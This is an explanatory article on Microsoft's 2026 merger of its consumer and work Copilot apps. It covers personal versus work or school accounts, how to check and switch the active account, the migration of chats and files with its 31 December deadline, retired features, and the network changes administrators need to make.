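# Personal and work or school accounts in Microsoft's unified Copilot app

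## The two apps, the two kinds of account and the merger

Microsoft Copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions, drafts text, makes images and works with Office files. Until August 2026, Microsoft offered it in two apps, one for people at home and one mainly for employees and students. That month the company began merging them into a single app, officially named Microsoft Copilot, which accepts a personal account, a work or school account, or both. Microsoft (2026) says that data a user enters under one account does not flow to the other. This assurance appears in message center post MC1454108, one of the numbered notices Microsoft sends to the people who run its services inside organisations.

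### Who owns which account

A personal account is a Microsoft account (MSA) that an individual opens and owns, such as one used for a private Outlook.com mailbox or a family's Microsoft 365 subscription. The owner sets the password, accepts the terms and keeps the account when they change jobs. In the unified Copilot app, people can also sign in to a personal account with Google or Apple credentials.

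An organisation issues and controls a work or school account through Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. The employee or pupil who uses the account does not own it. Administrators create it, decide which apps the user can open with it, and can close it when the user leaves.

Each work or school account belongs to a tenant, which is one organisation's own space in Microsoft's cloud, with its users, data and policies. A university's tenant holds the accounts of its staff and students, their mail and files, and the rules its administrators have set. Someone who teaches at two universities normally has two accounts in two tenants. The same teacher's personal account sits outside both, and neither university administers it, even if the teacher signs in to it on a university laptop. (The university may well control the laptop.)

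### What the two apps did

The consumer Copilot app was a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. It offered free conversation and image creation, a voice mode, and extras such as group chats and AI-generated podcasts. Microsoft retired several of these extras with the merger.

Thurrott's *Microsoft is Unifying its Consumer Copilot App and Microsoft 365 Copilot* traces the Microsoft 365 Copilot app to a different origin, the all-in-one Office app, which Microsoft renamed the Microsoft 365 app and later the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. The app gave people access to their Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, with Copilot added.

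Before the merger, the Microsoft 365 Copilot app accepted both personal accounts and work or school accounts, and it had an account switcher, the menu for changing from one to the other. Microsoft's support FAQ on the merger separately addresses people who used this app with a personal account, and promises Copilot chat at no extra cost to those who had no Microsoft 365 subscription. Topedia's *How to deploy the new Copilot desktop app to pilot users* matches the consumer app to personal accounts and the Microsoft 365 app to work or school accounts, which is right about whom each app was for but not about which accounts the Microsoft 365 app accepted.

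For people with work or school accounts, the information Copilot can use also depends on their licence, whichever app they open. Copilot Chat comes at no extra cost with eligible work and school licences. It can use the web and whatever the user gives it, but it does not search the organisation's files and mail by itself. The Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, which the organisation pays for, lets Copilot draw on files, mail and meetings that the user already has permission to see. For example, an employee with this licence who wants to know what the firm agreed with a supplier in March can ask Copilot to look for the email, while an employee with only Copilot Chat has to find the email and paste it in first.

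According to Microsoft's *Manage Copilot*, a help page for administrators, as it stood in November 2024, administrators could switch off web search. The version without the paid licence could then answer only from the language model, while the licensed version could still base its answers on the organisation's own data.

Since 15 April 2026, most commercial users have also needed the Microsoft 365 Copilot licence for full Copilot Chat in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote, according to *Microsoft Resets Copilot Strategy* from the news aggregator Particle.news. The licence requirements do not apply to personal accounts. Their owners can chat for free up to a limit, which they can raise by buying a Microsoft 365 subscription for home use. Despite its similar name, that subscription is a different product from the Microsoft 365 Copilot licence.

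### One address, then two apps, then one app

Private users and employees once went to the same place. Both could open copilot.microsoft.com or bing.com/chat, and the sign-in determined which version they saw.

In 2024 Microsoft separated personal use of Copilot from work and school use. According to *Manage Copilot*, copilot.microsoft.com, bing.com/chat and the Copilot app served personal use only, while copilot.cloud.microsoft and the Microsoft 365 app served work and education only. Only the Edge browser still offered both. Anyone who tried a work or school account at copilot.microsoft.com got either a redirect or a notice to go elsewhere. The separation was less convenient for users, but it let a company block the personal addresses at its proxy, the server that its web traffic passes through, and leave the work address open.

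On Windows the separation was clumsier. PC makers had spent the year adding a Copilot key to their keyboards, but by the end of the year the app it was meant to open no longer accepted work or school accounts. Thurrott's *Microsoft Tells Business to Uninstall Copilot, Remap the Copilot Key* calls the result "a mess." It reports that Microsoft advised organisations to remap the key to the Microsoft 365 app, uninstall the Copilot app, and use AppLocker, a Windows tool for blocking chosen programs, to stop employees from reinstalling it.

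The names were still confusing, because "Microsoft Copilot" meant both the consumer product and the free chat for work accounts. In January 2025 Microsoft renamed the work chat Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and the Microsoft 365 app became the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, but the products' names were still very similar. An employee could have Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app without having Microsoft 365 Copilot. The consumer app, Microsoft Copilot, could also appear beside the work app on the taskbar, with a nearly identical icon.

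The 2026 merger reverses the 2024 separation without bringing back the old shared website. Thurrott interprets it as the Microsoft 365 Copilot app becoming the unified app, with consumers moving into it. Microsoft's notice to administrators supports this. It describes the change as a new name, icon and web address for the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, which keeps its application ID, the identifier that an organisation's existing policies refer to. The consumer app was therefore closer to being replaced than merged, which explains why people who used Copilot at home got a different app while those who used it at work noticed little.

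### Why Microsoft merged them

Microsoft says in its FAQ that the merger is meant to give "a simpler, more cohesive experience for everyone", and in its notice to administrators that it wants to simplify Copilot for customers. Five months earlier, in March 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had run its consumer AI work, told employees that the consumer and commercial Copilot teams would also become one (Nadella and Suleyman, 2026, *Announcing Copilot leadership update*). Jacob Andreou, formerly of Snap, took charge of the Copilot experience for both kinds of customer.

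Having two Copilot apps probably did confuse people, but simplicity can't be the only reason for the merger, since Microsoft also cited a simpler user experience, along with security and compliance, when it separated the two versions in 2024. The press has mostly pointed to commercial motives for the rest.

*Microsoft is building a super app* (Herrera, 2026) reported the plan in *Fortune* in May, citing two unnamed people familiar with it. They said that customers disliked moving between Copilot tools and that Microsoft wanted people to see more value in the product. At the time, fewer than 4.5% of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers were paying for Copilot features. By July, Microsoft had passed 30 million paid Copilot seats, up from 20 million in April. The July figure is about 7% of commercial seats, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business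 apps* (2026). The consumer app looked much weaker, with 38.5 million monthly users in July by a Sensor Tower estimate that GeekWire cites, against about a billion for ChatGPT.

Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* argues that the 7% figure proves Microsoft is struggling to get customers to pay and explains its hurry. The figure is low, but paid seats had grown by half in about three months, so the trend does not support that reading. The consumer figure seems to better explain the form the merger took. Microsoft's business product was growing while its consumer product was far behind its rivals, and Microsoft moved users of the weaker consumer app into the business app. This explanation is an inference, not one Microsoft has given.

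GeekWire gives another reason, less related to sales. Many people already use the same AI assistant at home and at work, so an app that accepts only one of their accounts doesn't suit them well.

By September the commercial aim was clearer. *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* (Herrera, 2026) describes the redesigned app as a way for Nadella to win subscriptions and to keep newer AI companies from sidelining Office. The app has a free version, but the full range of features requires a subscription or a workplace licence, and the most autonomous features cost extra based on use.

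### The rollout

Microsoft announced the merger on 13 August 2026 and started it that week with a small group of Windows Insiders, volunteers who test early versions of its software. The wider transition began on 18 August, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Unifies Copilot Apps for Work, School and Personal Accounts* (2026) reported. The table gives the schedule from Microsoft's notice to administrators, as revised on 21 August, followed by the later dates for the redesigned app.

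| Date in 2026 | What began |
|---|---|
| Mid-August | Worldwide rollout on mobile and web; optional early access on Windows and Mac |
| Early September | Standard redirect from the old work address, m365.cloud.microsoft, to copilot.cloud.microsoft |
| Mid-September | Worldwide rollout on Windows and Mac |
| Late September | Deferred rollout of the same redirect |
| 25 September | Microsoft shows the redesigned app with Home, Code and Autopilot |
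| 17 November | Home becomes generally available; Autopilot starts reaching early-access customers |

Windows Central's *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout*, published on the first day, gave late August as the start of the redirect. Microsoft then moved it to early September to give customers time to prepare. When Office Watch checked at the start of September, the new address worked but the old one did not yet redirect to it.

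On 25 September, Microsoft showed a redesign of the app that it was already rolling out, and the press had been calling it the "super app" for months. The company's announcement, which a Windows forum reposted as *Microsoft Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot*, describes its three parts. Home is the new starting page. It combines ordinary chat with Cowork, a tool that completes whole tasks for the user, and has Word, Excel and PowerPoint built in. Code turns a plain-language description into a small working application. Autopilot is an agent that keeps working while the user is away.

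Nadella told investors in July that the super app would be out by the end of September. But most of the new features went first to Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and Herrera noted that the company had set no date for general release.

The first parts reached general release in less than two months. On 17 November, Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Home and the built-in Office programs were generally available, that Code would follow in the coming weeks, and that Autopilot was starting to reach Frontier customers. Microsoft (2026) confirmed in its list of new features for November that Office editing inside the app had rolled out that month.

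By early December 2026, all the dates in the August schedule had passed, and the redesigned app had partly moved beyond early testing. Some people may still have been using the old apps, because the schedule gives only the start date of each stage, and Microsoft had told users from the outset to expect the change at different times.

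## Signing in, checking which account is active and switching

At the end of August 2026, Microsoft began requiring everyone to sign in before using Copilot. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Requiring Copilot Users To Login But Not For Copilot Search Answers*, found that even the Copilot button on Bing's home page led to a sign-in screen. The AI answers in Bing's search results still worked without an account. Anyone chatting in the app is therefore signed in, and the account they are using determines what Copilot can draw on and whose rules apply.

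### Signing in with one account

The steps are nearly the same for both kinds of account:

1. Open the Microsoft Copilot app on a computer or phone, or go to copilot.cloud.microsoft in a browser.
2. Sign in. For a work or school account, use the details the organisation issued. For a personal account, use a Microsoft account or choose Google or Apple.
3. Find the profile at the bottom of the navigation pane, the menu on the left of the app, and check that it shows the right account.

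Users can also start at copilot.com, where the Chat link on Microsoft's sign-in page leads to copilot.cloud.microsoft. New Windows 11 PCs should already have the app, according to Microsoft's Windows guide, and pressing the Copilot key or Windows key + C opens it. On a phone, the user has to tap a button to open the navigation pane before the profile appears. The layout may differ slightly between users because Microsoft was still rolling out the new Home page in November.

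The Google and Apple options lead to a personal account, so an employee who wants the company's Copilot should not choose them.

Microsoft's instructions conflict on whether people can sign in to the Windows app with a Google or Apple account. The getting-started guide lists both options for personal accounts without exception. The guide to Copilot Chat limits them to the web, phones and Macs, and says Windows users need a Microsoft account. Anyone who can't find a Google or Apple button in the Windows app can try the website.

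On a device that an organisation manages, users can sign in with a personal account only if the organisation allows it. Microsoft told administrators that Google and Apple credentials would also be relevant only where they allow personal accounts in the app. If an employee's personal account opens at home but not on the office laptop, the employer may be blocking it.

### Adding a second account

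Nobody has to add a second account, and an employee can keep using the app with a work account alone. Someone who wants both signs in with one first and then adds the other:

1. Select the profile at the bottom of the navigation pane to open the account switcher.
2. Choose the other account if it is already there. If not, choose the option to sign in with a different account.
3. Complete the sign-in and wait for the app to load again.
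4. Check the profile before typing anything.

Microsoft's getting-started guide does not list these steps, and button labels may vary between versions. Once both accounts are in the switcher, switching between them takes only the first two steps.

A user who isn't sure which kind of account they have can start with the email address. Microsoft says a work or school account usually goes with a work or school address, and a personal account with a private one. This isn't always the case, so the signs inside the app are better evidence.

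### Signs of the active account

Microsoft added some of these signs with the merger and kept others from the older Microsoft 365 Copilot app.

| Sign | Where it appears | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Background colour | In the app, with a different colour for each kind of account | Personal, or work or school |
| "Work" or "Personal" label | By the profile in the navigation pane, on the web and desktop | Personal, or work or school |
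| Green shield | In the work or school version of Copilot | Work or school |
| Work IQ control | At the top of Chat, next to the choice of AI model | Work or school |
| Organisation's logo | In a footer on the Chat screen, if an administrator has turned it on | Work or school, and which organisation |

The background colour is the easiest sign to notice, but users have to learn which colour goes with which kind of account. Microsoft told administrators that the colours would differ but didn't name them. A user with both accounts can learn them by switching once and comparing.

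The label under the profile is a clearer sign of which account is active. In August, Microsoft described only a "Work" label there. By November, its getting-started guide described both "Work" and "Personal", so a user of the current app should see one or the other.

Phone users have fewer ways to tell which account is active, because Microsoft's August notice limits the label to the web and desktop apps. It is unclear from the notice whether the background colour is also limited to those apps. The profile name may not help either, because many people use the same name for both accounts. On a phone, it is safer to open the account switcher and see which account is selected.

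The green shield stands for enterprise data protection, the contractual and technical terms that Microsoft applies to prompts and answers under a work or school account. Employees who used the older app will recognise it, but people who have only used Copilot at home may not notice that it is missing.

The Work IQ control is easier to mistake for an account switch. It lets an employee choose whether Copilot uses the organisation's files, email and meetings or answers only from the web and the AI model. An employee who turns it off is still using the work account, with the same protection, and has not moved to a private version of Copilot.

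Personal accounts don't have this control, so its presence suggests a work or school account. Its absence is weaker evidence of a personal account, because Microsoft's guide does not specify whether employees without the paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licence see it.

The web address is no longer a good sign of which account is active. It was often enough when work and personal Copilot had separate addresses, but personal Copilot is now also available at copilot.cloud.microsoft, according to *Microsoft says use Tenant Restrictions to block personal Copilot access*, an August 2026 blog post from Adam Fowler IT.

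The colour, label and shield don't distinguish one employer's account from another's, because Microsoft ties them to the kind of account. All three should look the same to a teacher with accounts at two universities, so the university's logo in the footer would be the most useful sign.

### The organisation's footer

Microsoft (2026) announced the footer to administrators in February in message center post MC1238432. The footer shows the organisation's logo at the bottom of the Chat screen. An administrator can label the logo "Approved by", "Provided by" or "Managed by", or leave it unlabelled.

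The footer is off by default. To set it up, an administrator:

1. Opens Org settings in the Microsoft 365 admin center, then Custom theme, then the organisation's default theme.
2. Checks that the Logos tab contains the organisation's logo.
3. Opens the Copilot Chat tab and selects "Add your brand to Copilot Chat footer area".
4. Chooses a footer style and saves the change.

The setting then applies to everyone in the organisation, so for now a school trust that runs several schools in one tenant can show only one logo across all of them. Microsoft plans to let administrators show different logos to different groups later.

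The footer arrived later than planned. Microsoft revised the notice eight times after publishing it, changing the notice's end date in five of those revisions. By the last version, the start of the rollout had moved from mid-July to August, and the expected finish from the end of July to mid-September.

Microsoft published that version on 17 September, around the time the rollout was due to finish, but did not confirm that the rollout had finished. The notice expired on 26 October, which removed it from the active list but does not mean that every organisation has the feature. An administrator can check whether their organisation has it by looking for the Copilot Chat tab in the theme settings.

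When Microsoft announced the merger, it suggested that administrators consider using the footer, which appears only under a work or school account. The footer helps most if employees know to expect it, because otherwise its absence could mean either that they are in a personal account or that their organisation never turned it on.

### What switching does

Copilot shows one account at a time. When Adam Fowler tried the switcher in August, the app unloaded the current account and reloaded with the other one. Microsoft Teams, which also accepts personal and work or school accounts in one app, opened a second window instead.

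Copilot uses the same window for work and personal accounts, whereas Teams lets the user keep work and personal conversations open side by side. Someone who switches Copilot to a personal account at lunch and leaves the app open will still be in that account when they return to work in the afternoon.

Fowler ran the test before the new desktop apps began their worldwide rollout in September, and thought the behaviour might change. Microsoft's FAQ confirms that users can switch accounts but does not describe the reload.

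People who need to see both accounts at once can use Copilot in a browser. Office Watch recommends the web version because it allows several windows with different accounts. Separate browser profiles are the most dependable way to do this, because each profile stores its own sign-in.

### When the wrong account opens

Early users had problems switching accounts. Adam Fowler IT mentions "a few bugs around account management" but doesn't describe them, so it is hard to tell whether Microsoft has since fixed them.

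An older example of such a fault appears in *New copilot app can't switch from work to personal account*, a thread on Microsoft's community forum (PS83Tech, 2024). The poster reported installing the Windows app and signing in with a personal account. This worked on the first day, but the next day the app went back to the work account.

The fix was to reset the app by deleting Copilot's cookies in the Edge browser. Cookies are small files that let a website remember who has signed in, and old ones can bring back an account the user thought they had left. One user in the thread had to delete the cookie again after the problem returned.

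That thread concerns the former consumer app, but the unified app could have similar trouble because it seems to be built in much the same way. Office Watch describes the desktop version as apparently the Copilot web page in a separate wrapper that uses Edge technology. If so, it also relies on a stored sign-in, though clearing cookies in Edge may not clear the app's. It is simpler to try signing out inside the app first.

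On phones, sign-in can fail before any account appears. In *cant log in to microsoft 365 copilot* (2026), a question posted on Microsoft's help site before the merger, an Android user reported a white screen that stayed at "looking for accounts", though they could sign in on a PC. A volunteer adviser suggested removing the Microsoft account in the phone's settings, adding it again and restarting the phone. The user did not report whether this worked.

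If the app on a work device keeps asking for a password or shows a vague error, the organisation may be blocking personal accounts. Clearing cookies will not help in that case, and the user should ask the IT department.

### Copilot inside Outlook

The switcher in the Copilot app does not apply everywhere people use Copilot. Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program, has its own arrangements, which differ between phones and computers.

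Microsoft planned an account switcher for the Copilot tab in Outlook for iPhone and Android, then dropped it. Its notice, *Account Switcher for Copilot Tab on iOS and Android* (MC1068268), is easy to mistake for one about the Copilot app because the title does not mention Outlook. The matching entry on Microsoft's public roadmap, *Outlook* (2025), makes clear that the switcher was for Outlook.

Microsoft originally planned to release that switcher in June 2025. It later moved the start to July and then September, and the expected finish to February 2026, according to the notice's change history. On 9 June 2026, Microsoft announced that it would not go ahead with the release "at this time".

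People with several accounts in Outlook on a phone can therefore use its Copilot tab only with their default account, and they cannot reach their other accounts' chat history or work data there. The cancellation did not affect the switcher in the Copilot app, which Microsoft said two months later continued to work as before.

The Copilot button in Outlook on a phone does not show which account is active either. Under a change that Microsoft (2026) scheduled for July, the button appears in a combined view of several accounts if at least one of them supports Copilot chat.

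The new Outlook for Windows has an account switcher in the Copilot pane at the side of the window. Microsoft began rolling it out in late April (Microsoft, 2026). It shows which account Copilot is using and lets people choose another without changing accounts in the rest of Outlook. It appears only for users with at least two accounts that support Copilot, and only where it might be unclear which one is active, such as in parts of the calendar. Microsoft told administrators that it does not appear in Mail.

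Collab365's *Outlook Copilot adds account selector for calendar users* (2026) recommends checking which account is selected before asking for help with a calendar, because Copilot might otherwise summarise or act on the wrong calendar. Outlook's pane has its own account setting, so checking the Copilot app is not enough.

### Before pasting or attaching anything

Office Watch warns that having both accounts in one app makes it easier to paste company material into a personal chat by mistake. A check takes a few seconds:

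1. Look at the label by the profile. On a phone, open the account switcher and see which account is selected.
2. For work or school material, look for the green shield as well. If it is missing, don't paste or attach anything yet.
3. With accounts at more than one organisation, make sure the right one is selected, since the label and shield will look the same for both.
4. After switching, wait for the app to reload and check again.

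## What happens to a personal user's chats, files and features

The merger most affects people who used the consumer Copilot app, as Fortune (2026) reported when it began. Microsoft is moving their chats and files to the unified app and has retired several of their features. People who already used the Microsoft 365 Copilot app with a personal account will notice much less change.

Anyone with old chats in the consumer app should sign in to the unified app by 31 December 2026, using the same personal account they used there. Chats that haven't moved by then can't move later, according to Xcelcor's *Old Copilot chats must move by December 31* (2026), which relies on Microsoft's support pages.

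### People who used only the consumer app

Microsoft says personal users' chat history and most of their content will move with them. On a computer, they need to do little because the website redirects them to the new version and Copilot guides them through the change.

Personal users have to download the updated app from the App Store or Google Play to keep using Copilot on a phone. Microsoft calls it an updated version, while Office Watch calls it a new app. Office Watch's description may be more accurate, since the unified app is largely the old Microsoft 365 Copilot app under another name.

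Chatting, making images and uploading files are still free, within limits that depend partly on how busy the service is. A user who reaches a limit can wait or buy a Microsoft 365 subscription, which is also required for agents and longer tasks. Microsoft has acknowledged that some people will reach the free limits sooner than before, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft’s Copilot Merge Eats Your OneDrive Space and Cuts Features*.

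New features also let these users open Word, Excel, Outlook and their Office files from the Copilot app and connect their email, calendar and cloud storage so that Copilot can use what is in them.

### People who used the Microsoft 365 Copilot app with a personal account

These users keep their current app, with a new icon and small changes to the menus. On Windows, the taskbar icon may change automatically. On a phone, the update may install automatically, or the user may have to request it in the app store.

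The main change is that people without a Microsoft 365 subscription can now chat with Copilot in the app at no extra cost, without changing anything in their account.

Free chat in the Copilot app doesn't include Copilot features in Word or Excel. Office Watch says the merger doesn't affect Copilot inside the Office programs, so anyone who needed a subscription to use it there will probably still need one.

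### People who used both apps

If someone used both apps with the same personal account, Microsoft combines the two chat histories in the unified app, along with the images and other content they made with Copilot.

Microsoft merges chats from two apps if they belong to the same personal account, but it doesn't merge them with chats from a work or school account. Its wording is easy to misread because it tells these users both that their chats "will be merged" and that chats "remain separate between account types".

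For example, a bookkeeper named Helen pays for a Microsoft 365 Family subscription. She used her personal account for both the consumer app on her phone and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on her home computer. At the office, she used the Microsoft 365 Copilot app with her work account.

| What Helen did before the merger | Account | Where the chat is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Planned a holiday in the consumer app | Personal | Her personal chat list |
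| Drafted a job application in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app at home | Personal | The same personal chat list |
| Summarised a supplier's contract in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app at the office | Work | Her work chat list, which she sees after switching accounts |
| Uploaded an office spreadsheet to the consumer app and asked about it | Personal | Her personal chat list, with the spreadsheet in her personal OneDrive |
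| Planned a party with friends in a group chat in the consumer app | Personal | Probably lost |

Helen now sees her holiday plans and her job application in one list, and neither appears in her work account. She may be surprised that her question about the office spreadsheet also stays in her personal account. Copilot keeps a chat with the account she used, whatever the chat is about. The spreadsheet is there because she uploaded it, not because of the merger.

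Helen's two chat histories might not merge if she used different personal accounts, for example by signing in to the consumer app with Google and to the Microsoft 365 Copilot app with an Outlook.com address. Microsoft promises to merge the histories only for people who used both apps with the same personal account. If the two sign-ins lead to separate accounts, she should expect to find some of her chats under each.

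### The 31 December deadline

In August, Microsoft told users they didn't need to do anything to prepare and that most updates would happen automatically. By 4 December, Xcelcor reports, Microsoft had posted a deadline on its support page, telling people with personal accounts to sign in by the end of the year to keep their old chats and content.

The chats still move automatically, but only after the user signs in. The deadline therefore matters most to people who haven't opened Copilot since the summer and may not know that anything has changed.

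Xcelcor, a consumer security site, prepares its articles with AI assistance and human review, so it is weaker evidence than Microsoft's own page. However, it quotes Microsoft's statement that content "cannot be migrated after that date" and includes a screenshot of the notice. Signing in takes about a minute, so there is little reason to risk missing the date.

1. Go to copilot.com or open the current Copilot app.
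2. Sign in the same way as before. Someone who used Google or Apple should choose that option again.
3. Check in the account switcher that the right personal account is active.
4. Look for the old chats in the chat list.

Microsoft hasn't made clear whether or when it will delete chats that miss the deadline, so letting the date pass isn't a reliable way to get rid of them. Users can delete old chats one at a time in Copilot, or all at once on the Copilot privacy page of their Microsoft account.

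Copilot's general memory keeps details about a user from one chat to the next, and it is also unclear whether this memory will move. According to Xcelcor, Microsoft rules out a move only for memories that Copilot Tasks saved. Some users may have to tell Copilot their preferences again.

### Files and OneDrive storage

Microsoft is moving files from the consumer Copilot app to OneDrive, its cloud storage service, including both files that users shared with Copilot and files that Copilot made for them. Users can then open and manage them like any other files in OneDrive.

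Office Watch warns that the files count towards the same storage allowance as the user's documents and photos, which it gives as 5 GB for free accounts. Someone with 4.8 GB in OneDrive and 300 MB of Copilot images would therefore go over the limit after the move without uploading anything new.

Microsoft's FAQ on the merger doesn't explain what happens to files that don't fit in a user's OneDrive. People whose OneDrive is nearly full should free up space before they sign in to the unified app, or download the files they want to keep.

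Office Watch interprets the move as a way to sell more storage. Microsoft mentions in the same answer that a subscription comes with more space, but that isn't enough to show why the company moved the files. Office Watch also acknowledges that the move helps users, who can find their old images and uploads in one place instead of searching through past chats.

Projects from the consumer app remain in Copilot but are now called Notebooks. Users can find them in the menu on the left.

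### Podcasts and Deep Research

Microsoft began retiring several consumer features on 18 August 2026. It removed some of them as it moved each account to the unified app, so the dates varied between users.

Microsoft retired the Podcasts feature on 18 August for both free and paying users. Existing podcasts became unavailable, and shared links to them stopped working. Before that date, users could download their podcasts from the website, one at a time. Anyone who didn't has probably lost them.

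Deep Research wrote detailed reports for consumers, and the old reports have survived. Microsoft's *Deep Research is being retired in the Copilot app* gives different places to look for them:

- Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers can open their old reports in Researcher, a similar tool that also writes new ones.
- Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscribers can open old reports from their chat history, but they can't create new ones.

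Microsoft doesn't list where people without a subscription can find their saved research. It says it won't delete saved research as part of this change, so their chat history is also worth checking. Users can open any report in Word and save it, which is worth doing for important ones.

Consumers now need the Premium subscription to keep writing reports like these in Copilot. It costs $19.99 a month, according to Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot*, or $199 a year, according to Office Watch. Office Watch suggests Notebooks as the closest free substitute, at least for research based on the user's own sources.

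### Whether group chats survive

Group Chat let several people take part in one conversation with Copilot. Microsoft is ending it, but has published two contradictory statements about what happens to the old conversations.

In mid-August, Microsoft's main FAQ on the merger said that Microsoft would turn each group chat into an individual chat with Copilot. The user would keep their own messages but lose access to the other participants' prompts and images. However, Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* says that users will lose their group chat history, and that threads, messages and images "will not carry forward" after the account updates.

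The press repeated both versions. Windows Central reported that the chats would be lost, as did TechRepublic's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps as Features Disappear Starting Aug. 18* (2026), which relied on The Verge. Redmond Channel Partner and Office Watch reported that Microsoft would convert the chats.

The evidence favours the reports that the chats are lost. Microsoft already answered "Yes" on 13 August and kept that answer when it revised other parts of the page later that month. Xcelcor checked Microsoft's support pages in December and also found that group chats hadn't carried over.

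If Microsoft converted a group chat, a user whose account has already moved can find it in the chat list, where it will look like an ordinary conversation with Copilot. The other participants' images will be missing whether or not the chat was converted, so the best chance of recovering them is to ask the people who made them.

### Smaller losses

Mico, the animated character that reacted during voice conversations, has moved to Learn Live, Copilot's tutoring feature. People can still talk to Copilot. Their old voice conversations move with their other chats, but any colours or looks they chose for Mico do not.

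Microsoft is also closing Copilot Labs, where people could try experimental features. Content they made there, such as 3D models and audio clips, doesn't move to the unified app. Microsoft expects to offer future experiments through Frontier and a separate site called MAI Playground.

Xcelcor reports that Copilot on Samsung and LG televisions ended on 1 December. In August, TechRepublic wrote that Copilot Health might be unavailable at times during the rollout, but Microsoft described the interruptions as temporary.

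### What to save before signing in

By December, many accounts have already moved. Someone who still has the old consumer app should save a few things before signing in to the new one:

- **Important chats.** Copy the text into a document. Xcelcor found no export tool for chat history in Microsoft's help pages.
- **Group chats.** Copy the messages and download all the images, including those that other people made.
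- **Content from Copilot Labs.** Download it to the computer or phone.
- **Deep Research reports.** Open them in Word and save them.

Most users won't need these copies of their ordinary chats, because Microsoft says the chats will move. The copies matter more for group chats and Labs content, which people may not be able to recover afterwards.

### Problems after the move

In late October, some people couldn't open Copilot in the sidebar of the Edge browser. They saw a message saying that Copilot was moving to "the new experience", which could take a few days and require a restart of Edge. Windows Central's *Microsoft pushed Copilot hard in Edge, now some users can't access it* reports that several of the site's staff and some Reddit users saw the message.

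According to the message, chat history and settings would be available in the sidebar once the move was complete, and people should use copilot.com until then. A user who sees this message therefore has no reason to think their chats are gone, but may have to use the website or the app for several days.

Chats can also be missing from the unified app for a while after the first sign-in. Xcelcor reports that Microsoft advises checking the account first, then closing and reopening the app or refreshing the web page. While the move is under way, Copilot may show a link to the existing chats. If they still don't appear, the user can select the three dots at the top right, then "Send feedback" and "Report a problem". The best time to do this is well before 31 December, while Microsoft can still move the chats.

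## What businesses and schools have to do

The merger requires little work from most organisations, because the unified app is largely the Microsoft 365 Copilot app that their staff already use. Organisations have more to do if they filter web addresses closely or used certain older settings to keep Copilot Chat off phones. Schools also have to record their students' ages, a requirement that predates the merger and determines which students can use Copilot.

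### What stays the same

Microsoft told administrators in MC1454108 that security, compliance and privacy controls would not change for work and school accounts. The application ID also stays the same, so rules an organisation has attached to it should still work. For example, a firm that requires a second proof of identity to open the app shouldn't have to write that rule again.

This promise covers rules for the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. Rules for the former consumer app may not carry over, and Microsoft warns that at least one, a policy that kept the app out of Recall's snapshots on Windows, does not. An organisation that blocked the consumer app with AppLocker in 2024 should check whether its rule affects the new app.

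Microsoft's recommended network settings also stay the same. The app's new web address, copilot.cloud.microsoft, is in the same cloud.microsoft domain as the old one, m365.cloud.microsoft, so organisations that already allow the whole domain don't need to update their settings.

### Why users and administrators got different advice

Microsoft says in its FAQ that people do not need to prepare for the update, but in MC1454108 it recommends that administrators tell users about the change, revise training and help pages, and consider testing the new desktop app.

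According to the FAQ, users don't need to prepare, and that is right for most of them. Some administrators do need to prepare, because if a company's firewall blocks the new address, its employees can lose Copilot and can't fix that themselves. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps Into a Single User Experience*, written for colleges and universities, was too broad in reporting that administrators didn't need to prepare either.

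### Testing the desktop app

Administrators could try the new desktop app on selected Windows and Mac devices from 18 August 2026, about four weeks before the general rollout. According to itelio's *Microsoft Copilot app*, a copy of Microsoft's notice about the test, the new version is built on Chromium, the open-source browser code behind Edge and Chrome. The app was worth testing because this change went beyond its new name and icon.

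The recommended steps were:

1. Choose a group of Windows and Mac devices that represents the organisation's computers.
2. Check that the network allows the addresses Microsoft Edge uses for updates, because the Copilot app needs them for its own update.
3. Tell the people who use those devices what will change.
4. Install the update, watch for problems and use the results to plan the wider rollout.

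The test was optional, and the general rollout has since begun. The second step is still relevant because blocked update addresses could explain why some computers keep the old version.

Some organisations may have the app without having chosen it. In June 2026, Microsoft resumed installing it automatically on Windows devices that have the Microsoft 365 desktop programs, unless an administrator opted out. It expected to finish by mid-July, a month before the merger. Administrators who think the merger doesn't concern their organisation should check whether the app is installed on its computers.

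### Preparing for the new web address

The deferred stage of the redirect to copilot.cloud.microsoft came later than the August schedule had planned. Microsoft (2026) gave the newer dates in a separate notice, MC1462915, which it last revised on 8 October:

| Organisation | Start of the redirect |
|---|---|
| Its network allows copilot.cloud.microsoft | Early September 2026 |
| All others | Early November 2026 |

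Another paragraph of the same notice still gives October for organisations that may have blocked the address. The November date is probably right, because it appears in the rollout schedule. An organisation that still blocks the address in December has missed both dates, and its users may already have problems.

Microsoft warns that blocking any part of the cloud.microsoft domain can stop Copilot from working in the desktop app and the Edge browser as well as on the website, because services behind the app use the same domain.

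To find and remove a block, an administrator should:

1. Run the Microsoft 365 Connectivity Test tool from the organisation's own network.
2. Look for old rules that block copilot.cloud.microsoft. They may be in the firewall or proxy, in a filter that blocks whole categories of website, or in Entra's sign-in policies.
3. Allow the whole cloud.microsoft domain. Microsoft doesn't support allowing only some of the addresses in it.
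4. Ask the organisation's Microsoft account representative about other options if this isn't possible.

Microsoft (2026) also moved Copilot Chat in the Edge sidebar from an outlook.office.com address to one in the cloud.microsoft domain, and asked organisations that manage lists of allowed or blocked addresses to act by 24 September. An organisation that had blocked the old address to keep Copilot out of Edge would need another way to block Copilot.

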